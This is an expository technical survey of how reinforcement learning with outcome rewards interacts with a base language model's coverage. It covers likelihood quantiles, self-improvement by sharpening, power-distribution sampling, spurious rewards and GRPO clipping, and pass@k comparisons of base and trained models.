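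Let α be the base model's probability of the correct response, and suppose that it is at least this high on nearly all prompts. With one attempt per prompt, a policy gradient method reaches an average error of ε after about 1/(αγ²ε) attempts. It does better if it tries the current policy first and searches with repeated exploratory samples only when that fails. The number of attempts then falls to about

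(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

because the policy makes only about 1/γ² mistakes in total, and each mistake triggers one search of about 1/α samples. The table gives both counts for γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Base probability α | One attempt per prompt | Repeated attempts after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200,000 | 12,000 |
| 0.00001 | 200 million | 10 million |
| 32⁻¹²⁸, or about 10⁻¹⁹³ | about 10¹⁹⁶ | about 5 × 10¹⁹⁴ |

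The first two rows illustrate what Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call the on-support case, in which α shrinks at most polynomially as responses get longer. The last row illustrates the off-support case, in which the base model does no better than picking 128 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 32, and the cost grows exponentially with response length. Both cases can occur in the same model on different prompts.

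The paper combines them into one number, the *likelihood quantile* Q(ε). The base model's probability of the correct response falls below Q(ε) on a fraction ε of prompts. A policy can fail on the worst 5% of prompts and still reach an error of about 5%, so the number of attempts needed for that error depends on Q(0.05). If Q(0.05) is 0.001, the repeated-attempt method needs about (1,000 + 20)/γ² attempts. The coverage coefficient, by contrast, depends on the single worst prompt. The paper also proves that no learner with the same access can do much better in the worst case, at least for margins below 1/L.

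The *base model barrier* follows from applying this to pretraining. With n correct examples and a suitable step size, ordinary pretraining achieves an error of about 1/(γ²n), which is 1% when γ = 0.1 and n = 10,000. A developer might want to use reinforcement learning to lower this to 0.5%. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, for any pretraining method that outputs a model of this kind, there is a data distribution on which Q(0.005) is no higher than V^(−L) unless n is on the order of 20,000. But with somewhat more than 20,000 examples, pretraining would reach 0.5% by itself. On such a distribution, outcome rewards can't substantially reduce the error without an impractical number of samples.

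Reinforcement learning can still be useful in practice. The worst-case distribution has few prompts of intermediate difficulty, but real base models solve many problems in some of their attempts, say 5% or 30%. These problems are on-support, and training can lift pass@1 so much by raising their success rates. The barrier applies to the remaining prompts. Learning a reward model from a small number of labels wouldn't remove it, because the lower bound also applies to queries to a learned reward model.

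In a synthetic experiment, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu pretrained a small linear model on 32 clusters of prompts, with 32 possible tokens and responses of length 128. For four clusters, the correct response had a base probability below 10⁻¹². They then trained the pretrained model for 4,000 policy gradient steps with 1,024 samples each. The probability of a correct response stayed near zero for the four clusters, while prompts with higher starting probabilities improved. About four million samples have practically no chance of including a response that rare, so the model could improve on these clusters only by learning from the others. Little could transfer, because prompts from different clusters have nearly perpendicular features, apart from a shared part that encodes which token follows which. When the model received a reward for every correct partial response, the average probability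 over the four clusters rose.

Their test on real models is weaker evidence. They drew 64 answers per problem from Qwen3-8B-Base and from its post-trained version, Qwen3-8B, on 500 mathematics problems. The post-trained model had the higher likelihood quantile over part of the range of ε, but the quantile was zero for both models when ε was small enough. They take this to suggest that post-training didn't extend the model's support. However, 64 failures in a row are compatible with a success probability of up to 4.6%, which is far above the exponentially small probabilities in the theory.

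### Where coverage comes from

Pretraining determines how much coverage the model has before any reinforcement learning begins. *The Coverage Principle*, by Chen and colleagues, examines why predicting the next token should produce good coverage. It measures coverage with the coverage profile Cov_N(π‖π̂), the share of π's responses that are at least N times less likely under π̂ than under π, where π̂ is the trained model and π is either the distribution of the training data or a target policy. This profile governs *best-of-N*, which means keeping the best of N samples. Suppose that, on one prompt, the target policy is always correct and Cov_N is 10%. The other 90% of its responses are less than N times rarer under the model, so the model's total probability of a correct response is at least 0.9/N. Drawing 5N responses then finds a correct one with a probability of about 99%.

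For the opposite direction, consider a reward that is positive only for the badly covered responses. The base model's probability of producing one of them is at most 1/N of the target policy's. With N/2 samples, its chance of finding one is therefore at most half of the target policy's chance with a single sample. So when Cov_N is large, best-of-N with this many samples will do badly for at least one reward function.

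The profile can overestimate the number of samples needed when only the final answer matters. If the target policy always writes one particular derivation, and the base model writes it with probability 10⁻⁹, the profile implies that about a billion samples are needed. But the base model might reach the same answer in other ways 1% of the time, in which case about 100 samples would be enough. Chen and colleagues define an answer-level profile for this case. They also note that their proof that coverage is necessary applies to best-of-N, and that the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning are still unclear.

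### Why the pretraining loss can mislead

The usual measure of pretraining is *cross-entropy*, the average of −log of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. Summed over a whole response, it equals the KL divergence between the data distribution and the model, plus a constant that depends only on the data. Chen and colleagues show that a small KL divergence guarantees some coverage:

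Cov_N ≤ KL / log(N/e)

To prove the bound, let X be log(π/π̂) for a response drawn from the data. Then KL is the mean of X, and Cov_N is the probability that X is at least log N. The quantity X − 1 + e^(−X) is never negative, and its mean is at most KL because the mean of e^(−X) is at most 1. Whenever X is at least log N, this quantity is at least log N − 1, which equals log(N/e). Therefore Cov_N is at most KL divided by log(N/e).

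For a KL divergence of 2 and N = 1,000, the bound is 2/5.91, or 34%. With a million samples it is 16%, and reducing it to 5% takes around 6 × 10¹⁷ samples. The bound gets looser as responses get longer. At 0.01 per token, the divergence is 5 for a 500-token response and 10 for a 1,000-token response, which gives bounds of 85% and 169% at N = 1,000. The second bound is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100%.

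Coverage can be good even when the KL divergence is infinite. Suppose a biased coin lands heads with probability 0.001, and a model estimates this probability as the fraction of heads in 1,000 tosses. There is a 37% chance that no toss lands heads, in which case the model gives heads a probability of zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, but the coverage profile is only 0.001 for any large N, because heads come up on only 0.1% of tosses. With 10,000 tosses, there is about a 97% chance that the model's estimate is at least half the true value, in which case the profile is zero for every N above 2.

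KL depends on how much the model underestimates a response's probability, while the coverage profile depends on how often it underestimates one by a factor of N or more. This is why a model can have good coverage despite a poor cross-entropy. But if a task's only correct response is heads, the model that saw no heads is useless, even if its coverage profile is good. A model can cover the training data well overall and still fail to cover a rare response in it.

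Chen and colleagues prove that fitting the training data by maximum likelihood, or equivalently minimizing cross-entropy, favours good coverage. Suppose a model gives 500 of 10,000 training responses at most 1/1,000 of their true probability. Each of these responses lowers the model's log-likelihood by at least log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 relative to the true distribution, for a total of about 3,450. To be the best fit, the model would have to offset this loss by fitting accidental features of the other 9,500 responses, and the complexity of the model class limits how much it can gain that way. The loss per response grows with N, the factor by which the model underestimates the probability (1,000 here), so failures at larger N must be rarer.

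For linear next-token models with d weights, this gives a coverage profile that shrinks roughly as d/n with n training examples and depends only logarithmically on response length. The KL divergence can grow in proportion to length for these models. The proof assumes that the model class contains the true data distribution and that training finds the best fit. Stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size can produce a profile that gets worse as responses get longer. Chen and colleagues show that normalizing the gradients removes this dependence in their linear setting, and they suggest, without proof, that the Adam optimizer has a similar advantage.

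Experiments on a synthetic graph-reasoning task tested these ideas. KL and the coverage profile normally can't be measured for real text because the true distribution is unknown, but it is known for a synthetic task. One experiment recorded KL, coverage and pass@N at successive training checkpoints. KL kept improving while coverage sometimes got worse. KL and coverage predicted pass@N about equally well for small N, but coverage predicted it better for large N. The checkpoint with the lowest KL was therefore not the best starting point for drawing many samples.

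In another experiment with varying response lengths, KL at the end of training was proportional to length, while the coverage profile barely changed. The bound KL/log(N/e) was therefore much too pessimistic here.

Chen and colleagues also tried a way to pick a checkpoint without knowing the true distribution. They compared each candidate with every other candidate, measuring how often the other one gave a held-out response at least N times more probability. They scored each candidate by the highest of these frequencies and chose the one with the lowest score. On the graph task, this method picked a checkpoint with better pass@N than the one picked by KL.

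Good coverage of the data helps with a later task only if the data contains good responses to that task. If 10% of responses from the data distribution are correct and the model's coverage profile relative to that distribution is 1% at N/10, the shortfall with about N samples is guaranteed to be at most around 10%. The theory also assumes that pretraining and the later task have the same distribution of prompts, and the guarantee weakens further where they differ.

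### Fixed features and shared prompts

Both lower bounds on finding responses assume that features stay fixed throughout training. Real training usually changes every layer of a network, so it also changes which responses the network treats as similar. Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that fine-tuning behaves approximately as if the features were fixed, but they consider the extension to realistic nonlinear models perhaps their most important open question.

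Their Theorem 2.1 also uses a single prompt, which rules out learning from other prompts, something even a linear softmax policy can do when prompts share features. Suppose the correct response has a probability of 1% on prompt A and one in a million on prompt B. Suppose also that the two correct responses have identical features and all wrong responses have features of zero. Training on A alone until the model succeeds 99% of the time multiplies the odds of success on A by 9,801. The same weight change multiplies the odds on B by 9,801, which raises the probability of a correct response to B to almost 1%, even though the model has never sampled one. Ordinary sampling can then find correct responses to B.

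If the two feature vectors have equal length and a cosine of 0.5, the same training on A multiplies the odds on B by 99, raising its probability to about 0.01%. If they are perpendicular, the training doesn't change the odds on B. The text games of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues included a case of transfer between prompts. How much a large model gains from such transfer depends on how similar its internal features are across prompts, which the coverage coefficient of a single prompt can't measure.

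## Self-improvement without outside feedback

The rewards discussed so far come from outside the model. Some developers instead have a model score its own responses, then train it on the ones it scored highest. This often improves the model's accuracy, which seems to conflict with the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. The theorem implies that processing a model's outputs cannot add information about the right answers that the model didn't already contain.

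*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) argues that models are held back by computation rather than missing information. A good response may be easy for a model to recognize but hard for it to generate, much as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving one. Training can move probability toward responses that the model already rates highly, which the paper calls *sharpening*. This does the searching in advance, so it doesn't have to be repeated for every prompt.

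### The likeliest response

Their theory uses the simplest possible self-reward, the log-probability of the whole response:

r_self(y|x) = log π_base(y|x)

Scoring a given response this way takes little compute, because it only requires adding up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. Finding the response with the highest score is much harder. The usual shortcut is *greedy decoding*, which picks the most probable token at each step, but it can miss the most probable response even when responses are only two tokens long.

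| First token | Second token | Whole response |
|---|---|---|
| A (0.6) | C (1/3) | 0.20 |
| A (0.6) | D (1/3) | 0.20 |
| A (0.6) | E (1/3) | 0.20 |
| B (0.4) | F (0.9) | 0.36 |
| B (0.4) | G (0.1) | 0.04 |

Greedy decoding starts with A and ends with a response of probability 0.20, although BF has a probability of 0.36. It is guaranteed to find the most likely response only if that response has a probability above one half. In that case, every opening segment of the response also has a probability above one half, so no other token can be more likely than the response's next token at any step. Sharpening therefore only has to raise the most likely response's probability above one half for greedy decoding to find it.

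Finding a model's most likely response can be NP-hard, which means no known algorithm does it efficiently on every input. Huang and colleagues prove this with a model whose first tokens assign each point of a network to one of two sides by coin toss. The more links run between the two sides, the more likely a later token is to be +1. Sampling from this model and scoring a response are both easy. But the most likely response gives the division with the most links between the sides, and finding that division is NP-hard. With 100 points, the most likely response has a probability of around 10⁻³⁰, so sampling won't find it either.

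### SFT-Sharpening and its coverage condition

*SFT-Sharpening* uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate examples. For each of n prompts, the developer samples N responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest log-probability under that model. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the n kept responses. If this works, one sample from the new model is as good as the best of N from the base model.

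It can work only if the N samples usually include the likeliest response, y\*(x). Huang and colleagues measure this with their own coverage coefficient:

C_cov = average over prompts x of 1/π_base(y\*(x)|x)

Unlike the coefficient that Foster and colleagues use, C_cov averages over prompts instead of taking the worst case, and its target is the base model's own most likely response. If that response has a probability of 5% on half the prompts and 0.05% on the other half, C_cov is (20 + 2,000)/2 = 1,010.

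Suppose the developer wants the trained model to give the likeliest response a probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of prompts. Ignoring constants and smaller logarithms, SFT-Sharpening needs n ≈ log|Π|/(δε) prompts, where |Π| is the number of models that training could produce, and N ≈ C_cov/ε responses per prompt. The total is

C_cov · log|Π| / (δε²)

The value of N comes from an averaging argument. If 1/π_base(y\*(x)|x) averages C_cov, it can exceed C_cov/ε on at most a fraction ε of prompts.

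Their lower bound is nearly the same. For a worst-case class of models, any algorithm that draws the same number of base-model responses for every prompt and reads their log-probabilities needs about C_cov · log|Π|/ε² responses, up to a logarithmic factor. The coverage term remains even though the learner can see log-probabilities, which Foster and colleagues' sampling oracle did not provide.

An adaptive version gets below this bound by choosing N separately for each prompt, which saves a factor of 1/ε. A second worst-case bound shows that the coverage term remains. The algorithm stops when the number of draws times the highest response probability seen so far reaches log(2/δ). With δ = 0.1, if the most likely response drawn has a probability of 5%, it stops after 60 draws. Any more likely response would have had less than a 5% chance of not appearing in those draws.

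The condition is hard to meet for long texts, where even the most likely response may have a negligible probability. Huang and colleagues suggest that C_cov may be small in practice, because repeated sampling often finds good responses. But experiments such as those of Brown and colleagues count every response that reaches the right answer, while this theorem requires one exact string. The appendix to Huang and colleagues' paper relaxes this requirement to accept any response whose log-probability is close to the maximum, which needs much less coverage.

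### How exploration removes the coverage term

*RLHF-Sharpening* uses the same self-reward in the KL-regularized objective from reinforcement learning. With r = log π_base, the optimum is

π\*(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x)^(1 + 1/β)

A smaller β means a higher power and a sharper distribution. The basic version fits the policy in the same way as online DPO, but it uses fixed pairs of responses from the base model, and its reward is the self-reward. This version still depends on coverage, and it also needs a *margin* between the most likely response and the second most likely. If the most likely response is only 1% more probable than the second, it takes a power of about 463 to make it 100 times more probable. SFT-Sharpening doesn't need a margin because it can compare their probabilities directly once it has drawn both responses.

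The advantage of the reinforcement learning version is that it can explore. When Huang and colleagues replaced the fixed pairs with a modified XPO, the active-exploration algorithm from the previous section, C_cov disappeared from the sample count. The new bound is roughly

SEC(Π) · log|Π| / (γ²δ²ε²)

where γ is the margin and SEC(Π), the sequential extrapolation coefficient, measures how hard it is to predict rewards across the model class from samples already seen.

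Linear softmax models show why this can help. If the base model has weights θ\*, the difference in log-probability between two responses to one prompt is ⟨θ\*, φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′)⟩, which gives a linear equation for θ\*. With 100 features, 100 independent equations determine all the weights, and therefore the relative probability of every response, including those never sampled. Multiplying θ\* by 1 + 1/β gives the sharpened policy. For this class, SEC(Π) is about d, the number of features, while C_cov can grow exponentially in d.

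This result is consistent with Foster and colleagues' lower bound, because exploration can reduce how much the learner has to observe without making the search tractable. XPO's sample count again leaves out the computation needed for its optimization, and the dependence on coverage reappears in that computation. In the network example, finding the most likely response is NP-hard even for someone who knows every weight.

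Huang and colleagues also let XPO look up the log-probability of any response, even one it has not sampled. They expect that worst-case model classes would still require coverage with this access, so the gain depends on structure like that of the linear models.

### Choosing the likeliest of 50 samples

This theory does not guarantee that the most likely response is correct. To test whether it is, Huang and colleagues drew 50 responses per question at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and kept the most likely one. They tested seven instruction-tuned models on six tasks: two sets of mathematics problems, one set of true-or-false logic questions, and college questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

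The selected responses were more accurate than a single random sample for every model and task. They were more accurate than greedy decoding for some combinations of model and task and less accurate for others, though each model improved on at least one task and each task improved for at least one model. Gains usually levelled off after 10 or 20 samples. More samples sometimes reduced accuracy, either because the model was weak at the task or because the most likely response was too short to include the necessary reasoning. Dividing the log-probability by length, or taking a majority vote on the final answer, generally gave larger improvements.

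At least one of the 50 samples was almost always correct, which suggests that a better self-reward could improve the model more. But four of the six tasks offer only a few possible answers, so 50 guesses would nearly always include the right one.

Fine-tuning on the selected responses preserved some of the gain. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose by 19% relative to greedy decoding for Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, and by 9% for Mistral-7B. These figures somewhat overstate the typical gain, because Huang and colleagues chose combinations of model and task where best-of-50 had looked promising and reported the best checkpoint from each run.

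### Sampling from a power of the base distribution

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sample directly from the sharpened distribution without the training. They call the distribution proportional to π_base(y|x)^α the *power distribution*. It is the optimum of RLHF-Sharpening with α = 1 + 1/β, so their usual α = 4 corresponds to β = 1/3.

Low-temperature sampling looks similar, but it raises each token's probability to the power α separately, ignoring the tokens that could come after it. The token tree shows how much difference this makes at α = 4.

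| Response | Base model | Low temperature | Power distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC, AD or AE (each) | 20% | 27.8% | 7.4% |
| BF | 36% | 16.5% | 77.8% |
| BG | 4% | below 0.01% | 0.01% |

Low temperature favours A because A is the more probable first token, and this makes the most likely response rarer than before. The power distribution favours B because B leads to one very probable response. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) describes a result by Ji and colleagues that the power distribution's weight for a first token is its low-temperature weight times a factor for the quality of its continuations. In the tree, this factor is 3 · (1/3)⁴ = 0.037 for A and 0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴ = 0.656 for B.

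Computing the factor exactly would mean summing over all continuations. Karan and Du instead use Metropolis–Hastings, a standard method that needs only ratios of probabilities:

1. Extend the text by a block of 192 tokens.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far, and regenerate everything after it.
3. Replace the old text y with the new text y′ with probability min{1, [π_base(y′)/π_base(y)]^α · q(y|y′)/q(y′|y)}, where q(y′|y) is the probability of proposing y′ from y. Otherwise keep the old text.
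4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then move on to the next block.

If the sampler regenerated the whole response in the tree from the base model, it would always accept a change from AC to BF and would accept the reverse with probability (0.20/0.36)³, or about 17%. With enough repetitions, the samples follow the power distribution, though ten steps per block only approximate it. Karan and Du estimate that the method generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

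They compared it with GRPO training on the MATH training problems. HumanEval contains programming problems and GPQA contains difficult science questions, so both are outside the training domain. The table gives percent accuracy from one response per problem.

| Model | Benchmark | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
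| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| | GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

On the Qwen models, power sampling comes close to GRPO in mathematics and beats it in programming. This is good evidence that the base models could already do much of what training appeared to teach them. But sampling at low temperature alone accounts for 19.4 of the 28.9 points that GRPO gained on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and power sampling adds only another 5.8. Power sampling's largest lead over GRPO, 59.8 points on HumanEval with Phi, is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because that GRPO run barely improved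 on its base model in mathematics and made it worse at programming.

*Power-SMC* (2026) targets the same distribution but generates many candidate texts in parallel. It runs 7 to 40 times faster than the Metropolis–Hastings version and matches or beats its accuracy in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

A test on harder problems was less encouraging. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied Karan and Du's sampler to Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from the AIME competition. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, it scored 10.0%, the same as standard sampling and below the 11.1% of greedy decoding. On 30 problems from 2025, it scored 13.8%, against 9.6% for standard sampling and 13.3% for greedy decoding. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition almost doubled, to 13.1%. This is probably because the model gives repetitive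 text a high probability, so a sampler that favors probable text can get stuck in it.

### The generation–verification gap

A model can also judge its responses in words instead of by their probability. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how useful these judgments are. If J(f) is the average score of model f's responses, and f[w] is the distribution after model g's judgments have filtered or reweighted them, then the *generation–verification gap* is

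gap(f, g) = J(f[w]) − J(f)

In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. Suppose a model answers correctly 40% of the time and, when checking its own responses, accepts 90% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Correct responses make up 0.36/(0.36 + 0.36) = 50% of those it accepts, so the gap over the original 40% is 10 points. The *relative gap* is this gap divided by the 60 points of room for improvement, which is about 17%.

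Song and colleagues drew 128 responses per question from base models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families and had each model judge every response once. On mathematics, small models such as Qwen-1.5 0.5B had practically no positive gap, although some of their responses were correct. When models reasoned before giving a score, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. This growth rate can differ between families, so the gap measured in one family can't be used to predict the gap in another.

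The gap also depends on the task. On factual questions, Qwen-2 72B answered 41.5% correctly, and filtering added less than 0.3 points. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognize it either. On 4-by-4 sudoku, filtering raised the same model's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%. The 7B version had no positive gap on sudoku, so a particular model may be unable to verify answers even when verification is easy in principle.

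Repeating the process soon stops helping. In Song and colleagues' experiments with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. Pass@k also fell at large k in the 7B model, possibly because it rejected rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones. Part of the first round's improvement came from the smaller models learning the required answer format during fine-tuning, rather than from the models' judgment.

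### Rewards that contain no useful information

If a model's latent ability is easy enough to elicit, even a useless reward may be enough. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and five different rewards. The model started at 49.4% accuracy on MATH-500.

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own majority answer from 64 samples | 27.1 |
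| A chosen incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing, with rewards assigned by coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Training with the majority-vote reward is a form of self-improvement, and it works nearly as well as training on correct answers. But rewards assigned by coin toss produce almost three quarters of the majority-vote gain, so most of that gain may not depend on the model's judgment of its own answers.

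Shao and colleagues trace much of the effect to a habit they call code reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. Starting each response with a sentence announcing the use of Python raised the model's accuracy to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence cut the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

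Random rewards shouldn't favour any response, since a response's advantage is zero on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the drift to *clipping*, a feature of GRPO that the simplified update left out. When GRPO takes several steps on one batch, clipping stops it from pushing a token's probability further once that probability has changed by more than a set factor. With a typical limit of 20% in either direction, a token at 0.9 can be pushed down only to about 0.72, but its upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach. A token at 0.01 can reach both limits. Random pushes therefore tend to favour tokens that are already common. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the consistent gains disappeared, and accuracy rose or fell depending on the random seed.

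Memorization is another possible explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results of this kind to benchmark problems in the pretraining data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that spurious rewards switch Qwen2.5 models into recalling memorized answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also studied clipped training with random rewards, using training data that its authors believe is uncontaminated, and found that the updates mainly change entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's choices are. Memorization and clipping could both contribute, because clipping might strengthen habits such as recalling familiar answers. Shao and colleagues' own results are consistent with this. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but rewards other than correct answers changed accuracy by only −0.4 to +4.5 points on AIME 2025, whose problems postdate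 the models' training data.

Spurious rewards almost never improved models from two other families, Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, and sometimes made them worse. The later version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several model families and using a spurious reward as a control. Rewarding correct answers improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 29.1 points over the untrained model, but by only 7.7 points over the same model trained with random rewards.

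## Comparing base and trained models by repeated sampling

If reinforcement learning mainly makes existing abilities easier to elicit, a base model should catch up with its trained version given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues tested this on a range of public models and found that the base models usually overtook the trained ones. They concluded that current reinforcement learning adds no new reasoning ability. Much of the later debate is about whether their measurements support that conclusion.

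### Where the curves cross

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared four models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B) with versions that another group had trained using GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. The six benchmarks ranged from school word problems to AIME. They also tested two pairs of programming models and one pair of models that answer mathematical questions about images. The starting model in each of these three pairs had already been fine-tuned.

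The researchers gave both models in a pair the same prompts, without worked examples, and sampled responses at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. They typically drew 128, 256 or 1,024 responses per problem.

The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models passed them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of 272 university-level problems in mathematics and science, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. The programming and image tasks showed the same pattern. Raising a trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's did not close the gap.

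To see how the gap develops, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Checkpoint | Training pass@1 | Training pass@256 | Test pass@1 | Test pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 steps | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
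| 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps raised test pass@1 by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by 0.8 points. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. Over those 300 steps, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5, so most of the later improvement didn't carry over to new problems.

Yue and colleagues also compared GRPO with PPO, RLOO, ReMax, Reinforce++ and DAPO. All six algorithms finished with a test pass@1 between 23.8% and 28.1%. Subtracting each algorithm's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256 gives what they call the "sampling efficiency gap", which measures how far a single attempt by the trained model falls short of what the base model can find in 256. They report gaps from 41.0 points for RLOO to 45.3 for ReMax, so all six algorithms leave most of the possible improvement unrealized.

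However, the same table shows no clear advantage for the base model at large k. At k = 256, PPO and RLOO reached 69.2% on the test problems and Reinforce++ reached 69.7%, against 69.1% for the base model. On MATH500, all six algorithms finished slightly above the base model. These margins amount to a handful of problems, so they are best read as a tie. GRPO's scores are identical to those of the 150-step checkpoint above, so training with the other algorithms probably also stopped before most of the decline.

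Training with groups of 32 responses instead of 8 raised pass@k slightly but left it below the base model's. Adding a small KL penalty made pass@128 much lower and left pass@1 about the same, although one might expect the penalty to preserve the base model's range.

Summaries of this work often combine three claims into the statement that reinforcement learning adds nothing new. The claims are that the trained model solves no problems the base model can't, that it fails to solve some problems the base model can, and that the base model was already likely to write everything the trained model writes. A fall in average pass@256 shows only that losses outweigh gains at 256 samples. Testing the claims separately requires data on individual problems and responses.

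### Sampling error when successes are rare

The pass@k estimator from the Codex paper is unbiased for any number of samples n ≥ k, but it can be very noisy. Yue and colleagues set n equal to the largest k on each curve. At that k, the estimate for each problem is 1 if any sample is correct and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability 0.005 per attempt. Its true pass@128 is 47%. With n = 128 samples, the estimate of pass@128 is either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.50. With n = 1,024, the model succeeds about five times on average, and the standard deviation falls to about 0.15.

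Averaging over many problems removes most of this noise. The 9-point lead on Minerva, which has 272 problems, is a lead of about 24 problems. Even if each model had a 50% chance of solving each of 80 of those problems, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of only 2.3 points. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one problem changes the score by 3.3 points and a small lead is weak evidence that one model is better.

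Noise matters much more when researchers label individual problems as solvable or unsolvable. Suppose a model has a 1/256 chance of solving a problem on each sample, both before and after training. In 256 samples, each version of the model has a 63% chance of at least one success. Noise alone therefore creates a 23% chance that the problem appears to have become solvable and a 23% chance that it appears to have become unsolvable.

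Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, give an exact test for this. Suppose the base model had no successes in 256 samples and the trained model had c. If the success probability hadn't changed, the c successes would be equally likely to fall anywhere among the 512 samples, so the chance that all of them came from the trained model is

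C(256, c) / C(512, c)

This is 50% for one success, 25% for two, 3% for five and 0.7% for seven. One correct response is therefore almost no evidence that training made a problem solvable.

### Counting problems lost and gained

Wu and colleagues compared models question by question, mostly using 1,024 to 16,384 samples but only 256 for OLMo-2-1B. They counted a question as gained if only the trained model solved it and as lost if only its starting model did.

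| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
| Kangheng-OVR-7B | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

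Losses exceed gains in every row. If training had left all success rates unchanged, chance would produce about as many gains as losses. A sign test that treats the questions as independent makes chance an unlikely explanation for the imbalance in the first five models, but chance could explain it in Phi-4, OLMo and Kangheng.

Losses outnumber gains partly because the starting models could solve far more of the questions in these benchmarks than they failed to solve. ProRL-1.5B-v2 lost 175 of the 2,563 questions its starting model could solve, or 6.8%, and gained 48 of the 841 it couldn't, or 5.7%. For OLMo, both rates were 12%.

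Results also vary by task. On a puzzle that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL answered 28% of questions correctly in one attempt, while its starting model answered 4%. With 1,024 attempts, the starting model reached 40% and ProRL reached 30%. On a set of graph-colouring problems, training raised pass@1 from 12% to 96%, but both models solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts tested.

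Chen and colleagues tracked 976 problems from the Minerva, AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench benchmarks while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The base model solved 711 of them in 256 samples. After 20 passes through the training data, the trained model no longer solved 152 of those, but it solved 38 of the other 265. The base model had solved 32 of the 152 at least five times, so sampling noise can't explain all the losses.

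The evidence for gains is weaker. Only 3 of the 38 gained problems had at least five correct responses. With hundreds of problems in the study, a few such results could arise by chance. At the second epoch, the count of gained problems was higher, at 70, but 43 of those had only one correct response. Wu and colleagues likewise found gains on AIME 2025 and Minerva at intermediate checkpoints, but these had become net losses by the end of training.

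Yue and colleagues list 23 AIME 2024 problems that the base Qwen2.5-7B solved. The trained version solved 19 of those and no others. In the range of programming problems they list, the trained model no longer solved four of the problems the base model had solved, but it solved one new one.

These measurements are strong evidence that, at these sampling budgets, a model given standard training often fails to solve some problems that its base model solves. The trained model also solves a few problems that the base model doesn't, so the measurements don't support the claim that training adds no solvable problems. Studies of long training runs and of tasks that combine several skills test for such gains more directly.

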